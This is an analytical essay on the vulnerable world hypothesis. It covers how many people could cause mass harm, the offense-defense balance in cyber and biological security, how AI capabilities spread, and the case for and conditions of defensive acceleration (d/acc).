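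Suppose that the residual has 8,000 members, about one in a million of the world's population, and that all of them succeed. Suppose also that devastation takes between one and 8,000 attackers, and that the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the roughly thirteen doublings in that range. Halving the residual to 4,000 then prevents devastation only if more than 4,000 attackers are needed, which has a one in thirteen chance, or about 8 percent. A hundredfold cut would remove about half of the risk. Making people slightly less murderous therefore helps little once everyone has the capability. It helps more while few people have it, and Bostrom suggests screening job applicants at the relevant laboratories in the first years after a dangerous discovery.

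Ćirković also suspects that totalitarian rule pushes some people into the residual, so intensive preventive policing could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence for it.

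### Wanting to and being able to

Nobody knows q for any real capability. The available evidence suggests that it has been very low, because people who want to commit mass murder have seldom had the skill. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports the views of Swiss life scientists, most of whom thought misuse of biological material very unlikely compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. The tools had been available for years, but the only large-scale misuse of research had been the anthrax letters of 2001.

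The standard counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bostrom notes that both Aum and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But the nerve gas Aum used in the subway doesn't spread from one victim to the next. The case shows that some organized groups do intend mass harm, but also that Aum fell far short of causing it despite having the intent and money.

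We can infer from this record that skill and intent rarely coincide, but not that intent is rare, because nobody can count the people who would have attacked if they had known how. If a tool supplies the skill, everyone else's safety depends only on how rare the intent is.

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extrapolated from past attacks. Earlier studies had found that a chemical or biological attack becomes about three times less likely with each tenfold increase in the number of victims, so an attack on Aum's scale, with over a thousand casualties, is about 30 times less likely than one that kills a single person. If there is one attack a year, the same pattern implies that the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than five billion people is 0.000014, and that an attack that kills 15 percent of humanity would happen about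 once in 35,000 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the extrapolation naive, and no recorded attack comes close to these sizes. If wider access made attacks a thousand times more frequent and the pattern held, an attack that kills 15 percent of humanity would happen about once in 35 years.

People who try to cause mass harm also differ in their ability to do it. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled a biological disaster as a chain of steps. In their model, an actor's chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. A powerful actor would probably be behind any disaster, because weak actors so rarely complete every step. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

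Suppose, for illustration, that ten strong actors each have a 90 percent chance of completing each step needed to cause mass harm, and a million weak actors each have a 10 percent chance. With ten steps, we should expect about 3.5 successes from the strong actors and 0.0001 from the weak. With five steps, those numbers rise to about 6 and 10. Halving the number of steps less than doubles the strong actors' expected successes but multiplies the weak actors' by 100,000. An AI model that reliably got its users through several steps would have much the same effect.

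When some steps in causing mass harm are harder than others, the hardest step does the most to limit how many people could succeed. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies to Sandberg and Nelson that one step is so much harder than the rest that only a deliberate and highly resourced program could produce an engineered agent capable of global catastrophe. He thinks that neither new biotechnology nor AI changes this. On his view, intelligence services should look for the large traces that such programs leave, and governments should worry less about controlling everyone's access to biotechnology. If Montague is right, the number of people who could cause such a catastrophe is small no matter how many people own the tools. But his argument is theoretical because data are lacking, and it would fail if somebody found a way around the hard step.

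The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people warn of individuals doing ever more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers, but that he has yet to see a data series showing it. He quotes Sandberg, who looked in 2018 and found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Preventing Catastrophic Bioterrorism* is more pessimistic, arguing that advancing technology keeps lowering the barriers to engineering pathogens and lets more kinds of people do it, including non-state groups.

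Both could be right, because barriers can fall for years without causing deaths as long as one difficult step remains. The lack of a trend in deaths is good evidence against a steady worsening, but weak evidence against a sudden jump of the kind Bostrom describes. Hanson also warns that extreme cases make bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more government against unlikely disasters that would justify less. His warning is a good reason to estimate the danger of one capability at a time rather than reason from black balls in general.

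### Mistakes by people who mean well

The more people who are able to cause mass harm, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake, even if nobody wants to hurt anyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all care about the common good, each of whom could take some step alone, such as publishing a hazardous discovery. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, the harm occurs when at least one member wrongly judges it to be beneficial. If each of N members has an independent chance p of making that mistake, the probability of harm is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

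Unlike q, p need not be tiny. Suppose the true value is −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about half.

In the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Many Australians could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two from England in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

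Bostrom and colleagues advise people in this position to be more reluctant to act the more people there are who could also act. In one version of their model, each person should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. Discussion can also help, unless the information they would have to share is itself the hazard. The opposite problem arises when any one member can block a step, because the most pessimistic member prevails and the group loses good initiatives.

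*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the advice and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support it. A society that had always waited for general agreement would have missed a great deal. But a society can tolerate mistaken pioneers only if their mistakes are limited or reversible, and publishing the weights of an AI model is not reversible. If ten developers could each publish an equally dangerous model, and each had that 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one would publish.

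## Measuring whether attackers or defenders gain more

Spreading a dangerous capability need not raise the risk of mass harm if defenses improve as fast as the number of possible attackers grows. Judging whether they will requires comparing how much the capability helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Scholars of war have studied this comparison for decades as the offense-defense balance, but they have not all measured the same thing.

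### Costs, odds and stakes

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea famous in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe, so they arm too, and all can end up worse off even though none wanted a fight. Jervis argued that the dilemma gets worse as attack becomes easier relative to defense, because each state has more to fear and more reason to strike early. It eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, since a state can then build fortifications without alarming anybody. Offensive and defensive hacking are hard to tell apart because attackers and defenders both search for flaws in the same software. The skills overlap so much that a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, suggests that military hackers can stay ready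 for attack by working on defense.

Jervis's concept of the offense-defense balance covered both how much attackers and defenders each get for their money and how much a side gains by moving first. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann treated the advantage of moving first as a separate matter and defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 million on its forces and a successful attack would require forces costing $3 million, the ratio is three to one and defense is cheaper.

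Even for a single technology, such a ratio may change as both sides spend more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, it doesn't follow that $6 million just overcomes $2 million. Success may also come in degrees. They therefore start from a function, F(A, D), that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments by attacker and defender. They derive two measures from it. The first is the ratio of spending needed to reach a given level of success. The second is the attacker's expected success at a given ratio of spending, which is more useful when everybody is about to get the same tool.

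Comparing costs can also mislead when the two sides have different amounts at stake. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, defines the balance for a particular pair of opponents and subtracts each side's costs from the value it places on its operations. The test case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the Belfer Center brief summarizing Slayton's article, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and did relatively little damage. On cost alone, the defense had the advantage, but a government considering an air strike might still have thought Stuxnet good value.

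Slayton also stresses organization, arguing that attackers seem to have a built-in advantage mainly because their goals are simpler and defenders manage their systems poorly. The balance is different for a bank with good engineers than for a town council with none, even if both run the same software and face the same criminals. Even costs are hard to measure. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million.

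None of these measures directly shows how much harm to expect. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* makes this point against an argument that uses a graph of deaths in conflict to show that the balance is stable. It objects that such deaths don't measure the balance at all. Nuclear weapons, for example, are very hard to defend against, but they have killed few people since 1945 because their few owners have held back.

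Harm may not rise steadily as the balance shifts toward offense. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they then pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but short, with small losses. That last result offers no reassurance about mass harm, since a successful attack with an engineered pathogen would cause great losses.

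### When both sides try harder

AI lets both attackers and defenders do more with the same staff and money. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more, and find that some contests favor attack at low levels of investment and defense at high levels.

If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, for example, an invader can go around, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much as half a wall. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortresses, along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

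Garfinkel and Dafoe model this with an invasion. The attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border, and each side can usefully deploy at most one unit of troops at each point. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 units break through. With three units each, 1.2 do. With five units each, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can bring no more than one.

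The same thing can happen in the search for software flaws. An attacker gains what security experts call a zero day by finding a flaw that the defenders don't know about. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that both sides search it independently with equal effort, x. Each finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−x), so extra effort yields less and less as the undiscovered flaws run out. The defender misses a given flaw with probability e^(−x). The expected number of flaws known only to the attacker is therefore

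100(1 − e^(−x))e^(−x).

| Effort on each side (x) | Flaws each side finds | Known to both | Known only to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 95 | 90 | 5 |

Doubling both sides' effort from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the number of flaws only the attacker has found from 9 to 15, but doubling it from 1.5 to 3 cuts that number from 17 to 5. So giving both sides the same search tool can help either one, depending on how thoroughly they were searching before. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's own version, discoveries rise linearly with effort until no flaws are left, but the number only the attacker has found still peaks when each side has found half the flaws.

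As both sides raise x, an attacker who wants to break into many systems may be hindered long before one who needs a single way in. At x = 3, the attacker's stock of private flaws has fallen by four-fifths from its peak, but the chance that the attacker has at least one is still over 99 percent. That chance drops below 10 percent only when both sides raise x to about 7, ten times their effort at the peak.

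The example also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favors the defender. Overlap seems to have been small among human searchers. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones, and the best later data tended to support his claim but did not settle it. A small overlap fits the low end of the table, where the defender's search removes only about a tenth of what the attacker finds.

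### When extra effort doesn't rescue the defender

The defender wins in the end only if fully covering a point stops the attack there, and only if it is possible to cover every point. Missile defense probably fails to meet the requirement of full coverage. If an attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, spread evenly, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile and Q is the chance that a missile hits if nothing destroys it. Suppose P is 90 percent and every surviving missile hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. To get back to one hit, the defender needs two hundred interceptors.

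Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptors could form a solid barrier around a ship in practice, even in large numbers, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and might hit friendly forces. Drones are more promising for defense because they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so a large swarm might one day saturate the air around a target.

Software can depart from the pattern too, because programmers keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 100 a year and each side takes four months, on average, to find any given flaw. The attacker finds it first half the time, and the defender then takes another four months, on average, to find it. So at any moment, the attacker knows of about 17 flaws that the defender hasn't found (100 × ½ × ⅓). If AI lets both sides search ten times faster, this number falls below two. If AI also lets programmers write ten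 times as much equally faulty code, it returns to 17.

Attackers can also keep using a flaw after the defender finds it, until users install a patch. In the same example, suppose users take six months to install each patch after the defender finds the flaw. The attacker can then use about 54 flaws at any moment, including some the defender knows about. Searching ten times faster lowers the number only to 50, while installing patches ten times faster lowers it to 19. Lohn observes that writing patches has historically been less of a problem than installing them, because updates may require restarts or break other systems. Testing updates faster may therefore help defenders more than writing them faster. Some hardware flaws may have no easy patch.

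Many attacks don't need a hidden flaw in the code. A con artist can talk a clerk into handing over a password no matter how well the code has been searched. A shortage of skilled people used to limit such attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organizations that lag behind in their defenses, notes that attackers needed skilled operators for most stages of an attack, from choosing a target to writing a convincing message. If AI can do that work, attackers can launch far more attacks. Suppose robbing a small firm brings in $2,000 but takes $5,000 of skilled labor. The firm is safe even with poor defenses, because the robbery would lose money. If the labor cost falls to $50, the robbery becomes profitable, even though the firm's defenses are no worse than before.

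### How long a head start lasts

New AI capabilities rarely reach everyone at the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models what happens as training gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and algorithms need fewer calculations. Training a system to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

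Cheaper training lets more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives everyone more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. A dangerous capability therefore tends to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders. Later a mid-sized company can train a model that has it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the biggest spenders have better models. The biggest spenders have also raised their budgets faster than anyone else, which widens their lead.

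A lead can protect people if the leaders use it for defense. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose a leading developer searches for the defenders with an effort of 3, while attackers with an older model manage 0.69. The attackers then have 2.5 private flaws on average, instead of the 25 they would have if the defenders' effort were also 0.69. But the developer has to look for the flaws, tell the people who can fix them, and give those people enough time to do so. If the developer publishes its model's weights, or someone steals them, others get the same performance without waiting for training to become cheaper.

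The lead also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending barely improved them and others could catch up. Leaders may still be able to run more copies of a model than anyone else, but otherwise the outcome depends on which side benefits from equal capabilities. Defenders benefit in the search for flaws, because if both sides find every flaw, the attacker has none that the defender doesn't know about. In other fields equal capabilities may favor the attacker, and even a lead may not be enough to protect the defender. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

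It is also unclear whether plentiful computing power favors defenders. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to use it for defense, but *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the rising cost of running the most capable models among the trends that could help attackers more. One plausible reason is that a defender must pay to protect a whole network, while an attacker can spend everything on one part of it.

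### Why experts list factors instead of giving a verdict

Lohn collected the main arguments that cyber conflict favors one side or the other and found nine for each. (The rows of this table are not matching pairs.)

| Advantages of defenders | Advantages of attackers |
|---|---|
| They design the systems that attackers must enter | One success is enough |
| They can limit the damage, for example with backups | They choose whom to strike |
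| They can watch their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They choose their goals |
| Intruders must get past every layer of defense | Targets are easy to find |
| They outnumber attackers and share information | Defenders have to keep services running reliably |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attackers risk retaliation and escalation | Defenders make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly |
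| Attackers lack legitimacy | Many systems depend on the same vulnerable parts |

Lohn then asked how AI might change each argument and 48 further claims about the character of cyber conflict, and identified 44 possible effects. They fall into five groups: changes to the digital world that both sides operate in, how systems are hardened before an attack, tactics during an attack, the incentives of would-be attackers, and the strategic consequences for states.

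Many of AI's effects on attack and defense work against each other. AI can let an attacker make many more attempts, so defenders have to stop a larger share of them to keep the risk the same. But each extra attempt may expose the attacker's methods and equipment. Inside a network, the defender can run a large model on powerful machines, while an intruder who tries to do the same, or who sends a lot of data to a model elsewhere, is likely to be noticed. AI can also remove the human fallback that limits the damage. For example, passengers can't take over a driverless car that has no steering wheel.

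Experts disagree even about which defenders will benefit most. Lohn thinks that AI with expert skills could let small organizations defend themselves as well as the best large companies do, and perhaps better, since they have less to defend. An analysis in Lawfare predicts that AI defense will work better for large organizations because they have more data to train it on. On that view, AI makes the least difference when state hackers attack large, rich targets. Much depends on whether small organizations can buy a service trained on data from thousands of other networks, and whether they do.

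Lohn gives no overall verdict, which seems right. The 44 effects are not weighted, so counting how many favor each side would not show which side gains more.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, step back from particular opponents and treat society as a whole as the defender. They propose looking at six things:

- the system's raw capability, both how many fields it covers and how good it is in each
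- who can use it, and in what ways
- how easily people can modify it or transfer its knowledge to another model
- how it spreads, including how tightly the developer controls its release and how easily others can build it into their products
- the safeguards in the model, and how well anyone monitors its use
- the surrounding politics and regulation

Corsi and colleagues test the scheme on disinformation. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that even professionals might believe, but it can also spot subtle errors in such advice. Modifying a model can remove its safeguards or adapt it to detect a new kind of propaganda. Because so many of the factors can help either attackers or defenders, the scheme is more useful for deciding what to examine than for predicting which side gains more. The factors also overlap. Publishing a model's weights changes who can use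 it, how easily they can modify it, how it spreads and whether anyone can monitor it, so an assessor who scored each factor separately could count one decision four times. Corsi and colleagues themselves call for measurable indicators and for maps of how the factors interact.

### What an assessor should measure

Good data may arrive late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence about AI's risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, while acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. An assessor can still ask for estimates of a few quantities:

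1. How much would the capability add to the success of a specified attacker against a specified defender, given what each can already do? The answer should cover poorly run defenders as well as the best.
2. Can defenders cover every route that the attacker could take, and how fast do new routes appear?
3. How long does it take from the discovery of a weakness until most of the people at risk have protection, and how long for the slowest?
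4. If both sides have the same capability, who wins?
5. How long will the leaders stay ahead, and how much of that time and computing power will they spend on defense?

The most common error is to give one verdict for a whole field, such as "cyber favors offense," when the answer differs between a bank and a town council, or between stealing files and wrecking machinery. Another is to count people as safe once a patch or a vaccine exists, ignoring the time it takes to deploy. Assessors also mistake heavy spending on defense for proof that attackers are winning, when the money may be buying real protection, or take a decade with few attacks as proof that defenses are strong. They can also mistake an advantage that defenders will have eventually for one they have now. In the flaw search, two sides that start with little effort have to pass through the years that most favor the attacker before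 they reach those that most favor the defender.

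## What defensive acceleration claims and what it needs

When a capability favors attackers, people may be able to change that by building better defenses. Supporters of defensive acceleration, usually written d/acc, want to do this deliberately by speeding up technologies that protect people, preferably ones that don't put anyone in charge of the people protected. If they succeed, a society could spread powerful capabilities widely enough to prevent a monopoly without making everyone's survival depend on its most murderous member.

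Vitalik Buterin coined the name "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He refined the program in *d/acc* (2025). In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), he drew on d/acc to argue that governments can force technology to spread without inviting catastrophe.

### Mountains and steppes

Buterin begins his case with geography. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. It has survived among larger neighbors partly because its mountains are hard for armies to cross. The hill peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, used similar terrain to stay out of reach of nearby states. The Eurasian steppe has no such barriers, and Buterin considers its political history the opposite of Switzerland's.

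Technology can make people harder to attack, as mountains do. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to go after people who spread a disease. Defenses like these are supposed to support freedom as well as safety, by giving governments less reason to coerce people.

This mechanism is more convincing than the geographic evidence, since Denmark and the Netherlands are flat and free, and mountains have sheltered plenty of warlords. Easy defense can also help a tyrant. A castle protected its lord from his own peasants as well as from other lords, so the political benefit depends on who has the defenses. Buterin allows for this, and says he wants Swiss rather than feudal defense.

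Buterin also explains what goes wrong when people adopt only part of the program. If they spread technology and neglect defense, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody who offers protection and then keeps power permanently. If they build defenses under central control, the center may be the source of danger. His example is Covid, which may have come from virus research that governments funded. If they try to slow technology down in general, whoever cheats most gets ahead. He concedes that nuclear nonproliferation has worked so far, but doubts that such restraint can last forever.

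### Forcing power to spread

Buterin wants power spread because he thinks the old limits on rulers are disappearing. A distant emperor could not watch every village. Modern transport made distance matter less, and AI may let rulers watch far more people than they could before, so that a few hundred people could keep control of a whole country.

In 2023 Buterin doubted that many competing AI developers would keep one another in check. On the Ethereum network, one program's share had fallen from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people worked to reduce it. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance. Nielsen (2023) shares this doubt in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, because information markets often end with one or two winners.

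Buterin also ran nine polls on social media, and in all of them a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single body monopolize it for that long, though Nielsen points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder tend to dislike central control. Based on these results, Buterin raised the possibility of banning research on extremely advanced AI and requiring developers to open-source the models that remained legal.

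*Balance of Power* makes the broader case for mandatory diffusion. One method it favors is adversarial interoperability, which means making a product that works with another company's product without that company's permission. For example, a printer owner can buy ink from another company, or a user can read a social network through an independent app that leaves out the advertising. The dominant firm then has less power over its customers, because they can escape its terms without replacing the printer or losing contact with friends on the network.

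Adversarial interoperability is an easy case for diffusion because cheap printer ink gives nobody a new way to kill people. A law that forced developers to publish the weights of their most capable models might give people such a way. *Balance of Power* relies on d/acc to meet this objection. It argues that more people can hold dangerous capabilities without disaster if protective technology keeps up and everyone can have it, so the safety of the mandate depends on those defenses.

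### Relatives of the idea

Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of differential technological development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Bostrom introduced that idea in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen reproduces in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Nielsen thinks this dismisses bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as people are right to lock their doors even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar.

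Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that make a hazardous technology safer, technologies that protect people from its effects, and safer alternatives that replace it. For coal power, these might be carbon capture equipment, a sea wall, and solar panels, respectively.

The two programs differ most over surveillance. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it makes rules easier to enforce. Buterin sees it as one of the main dangers.

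People also disagree about which technologies count as defensive. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to influence people's minds. Bostrom warned against forms of geoengineering that would let one person alter the climate, while others hope geoengineering will limit the damage from warming. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), partly because it might shorten the wait for defenses against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

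These disagreements affect where money goes, because funders already use the label "defensive acceleration" to choose what to support. Nielsen recommends repeated, independent reviews of whether a line of work still reduces risk. A funder should also ask who will own the result, since a vaccine that protects everyone when it is widely available can help an aggressor attack if no one else can get it.

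The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support similar policies with a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, with resilience, which makes society better able to withstand misuse and recover from it. In their view, nonproliferation is hard to enforce, concentrates power and leaves society fragile if the controls fail. They would rather put defenses where attacks arrive. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish a marketer from a con artist, but an email filter can check the links and the sender's record.

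Their argument assumes that AI will transform society over decades, so that institutions have time to adapt. But slow adoption may slow defenders more than attackers. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may first need a budget, a contractor and a time when it can take its systems offline.

### Four conditions

Defensive acceleration answers the objection to wide access only if four things are true of the capability in question:

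1. A defense is possible, at a cost people can bear.
2. It is in place before the attack.
3. It reaches people who are slow to protect themselves.
4. It does not give whoever provides it uncontrolled power over the people it protects.

If any of the first three conditions fails, people are left in danger, and if the fourth fails, they end up dominated. Moderate optimism about each condition is not enough, because all four have to hold. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold would be only about 41 percent.

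Destruction may be easier than protection. Nielsen (2026) observes in *Which Future?* that starting a fire is much easier than defending against one. But fire also shows that defenders can win against the odds, and without trying to make matches that can't burn down houses. People use safer building materials, install alarms and pay for fire departments, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014, or over $900 per resident.

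Fire is still a favorable case, because a fire usually destroys a building or a neighborhood and society can learn from the failure. It may not be able to do that after an engineered plague. Fire codes are also compulsory and enforced by inspectors, so the best example of making the world safe for a dangerous technology relies partly on public authority. But an inspector who is bound by a published code and answerable to a court has far less power over people than a master would.

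Somebody has to pay for a defense before the disaster it is meant to prevent. According to Nielsen, markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm themselves and notice it quickly. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years because crashes badly hurt airlines' business. Markets do much worse with asbestos, which harms people decades later, or with air pollution, which harms people other than the customer. Defenses against rare catastrophes have both problems. Even during Covid, when demand was extremely high, vaccine makers captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Nielsen also thinks d/acc doesn't explain how to make safety profitable.

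Buterin proposes new ways to fund projects that benefit everyone. One is quadratic funding, which adds more to private donations when a project has more donors. A project with a hundred donors of $1 each would get a hundred times as much as a project with one donor of $100, before the organizers scale payments to fit their budget. Critics complain that this turns funding into a popularity contest.

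His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors to compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to some outcome, and by how much. AI models then fill in the comparisons that no juror made, and the final answer combines the models that best match the jurors. The questions are narrow because people are bad at answering broad ones. In one study, people offered about $80 whether they were asked about saving 2,000 birds or 200,000. Both schemes may divide money more sensibly, but they still need someone to provide it.

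So far much of the funding has come from cryptocurrency. A windfall of Shiba Inu coins in 2021 paid for Balvi, a fund that has supported air-quality monitors, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests and vaccines, all on condition that the work be open source. 80,000 Hours promoted def/acc, a program at the startup investor Entrepreneur First, alongside its interview with Buterin. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and medical imaging, and on cryptography that lets people prove facts about themselves without revealing their identity. A year later he announced that he had withdrawn 16,384 ether, then worth roughly $45 million, to spend over several years on open and verifiable hardware and software.

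He has since begun writing about "sanctuary technologies", a term that the Ethereum Foundation made official in a 38-page mandate, according to Blockchain Commons. These are real projects, but the sums are small for the job. In 2014, Americans spent $45 million on fire safety about every 80 minutes.

Some defenses work even when many people don't take part. In a story set in 2042, Buterin imagines a virus that could have been five times worse than Covid but disappears within two months. Most buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and it is enough for 60 percent of people to wear masks when their devices beep and stay home when they test positive.

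Two defenses that are each too weak to stop an outbreak can stop it together. Suppose each infected person would infect eight others on average. Filters that prevent three-quarters of infections reduce this to two. If 60 percent of people then stop passing the virus on, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the average would be 3.2 and the outbreak would grow. The filters also protect people who don't know about the virus.

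Partial adoption usually helps less with software. If 60 percent of hospitals install a patch, an attacker can still break into the other 40 percent, whose patients gain little from the patches installed elsewhere. Buterin suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable when an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give large companies a strong reason to improve their security. But a small clinic with no security staff might just go bankrupt after the attack, so liability would work better alongside free tools and help installing them.

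### Defenses that need nobody's permission

The fourth condition separates d/acc from ordinary security policy. A practical test is to ask what the provider of a defense could do to the people who depend on it if the provider turned hostile.

| Defense | What a hostile provider could do |
|---|---|
| Air filters | Stop selling replacements |
| A vaccine with a published recipe | Very little, if others can manufacture it |
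| A vaccine that only one company can make | Withhold it, or set conditions |
| Verified code running on the user's own machine | Refuse future updates |
| A security service on the provider's servers | Read traffic, or cut users off |
| Constant monitoring of everyone | Find and pursue opponents |

Air filters and verified code (software with a machine-checked proof that it has certain security properties) protect people regardless of who they are or how they have behaved. Vaccines can too, but only if their makers can't exclude anyone, which is a good reason for Balvi's open-source rule.

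An open-source license is not enough to give most people control over their software, however. Nielsen could rewrite his open-source browser, but in practice he uses what its developers give him. Hardly anyone has the skill to modify such tools, and fewer have the time. He worries that people will become the property of toolmakers, however benevolent. An AI assistant might let ordinary users change their own software, but Nielsen expects this to help only a little, because describing the change you want also takes skill. Users who can't rewrite a program are still safer if they can switch to a rival's version, so the number of independent suppliers matters as much as the license.

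The other extreme is to monitor everyone. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that would continuously upload video and audio for machines to interpret. It might stop an attacker whom no filter could, but whoever ran the system would have power over every wearer. Buterin cites it as an example of what he wants to avoid.

Most real monitoring falls in between. A smoke alarm monitors a house and reports only to the people inside. In Buterin's 2042 story, thousands of devices share air-quality data using cryptographic techniques that make it hard to learn anything about a particular contributor. Nielsen thinks some surveillance is essential, since it has been central to progress in fire, nuclear and aviation safety, but he worries about the power it gives to the people who run it. He would like technology itself, or even the laws of physics, to limit what they can do. For example,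 companies that make DNA to order could check orders for dangerous sequences without decrypting them, and nuclear inspectors could confirm facts about a warhead without learning its design. He says nobody yet knows how to build surveillance in general this way.

A republican might still accept a defense that creates a watcher, because courts, elections and narrow legal powers can make the watcher answerable to the people it watches. But such a defense can't be counted as protection that needs no permission, and its supporters have to show that these controls would survive a change of government.

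### When defense does not catch up

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from his critics in AI safety. They said that building protective technology might work over half a century, but AI might match humans within three years and far surpass them three years later. Defenders would then have to slow the dangerous work as well as speed up their own.

AI can also design defenses faster, but Nielsen points out that defending a society often means coordinating all of it, which can happen only as fast as its institutions act. Making AI systems obedient doesn't solve this problem. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it confers raw power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI itself goes rogue.

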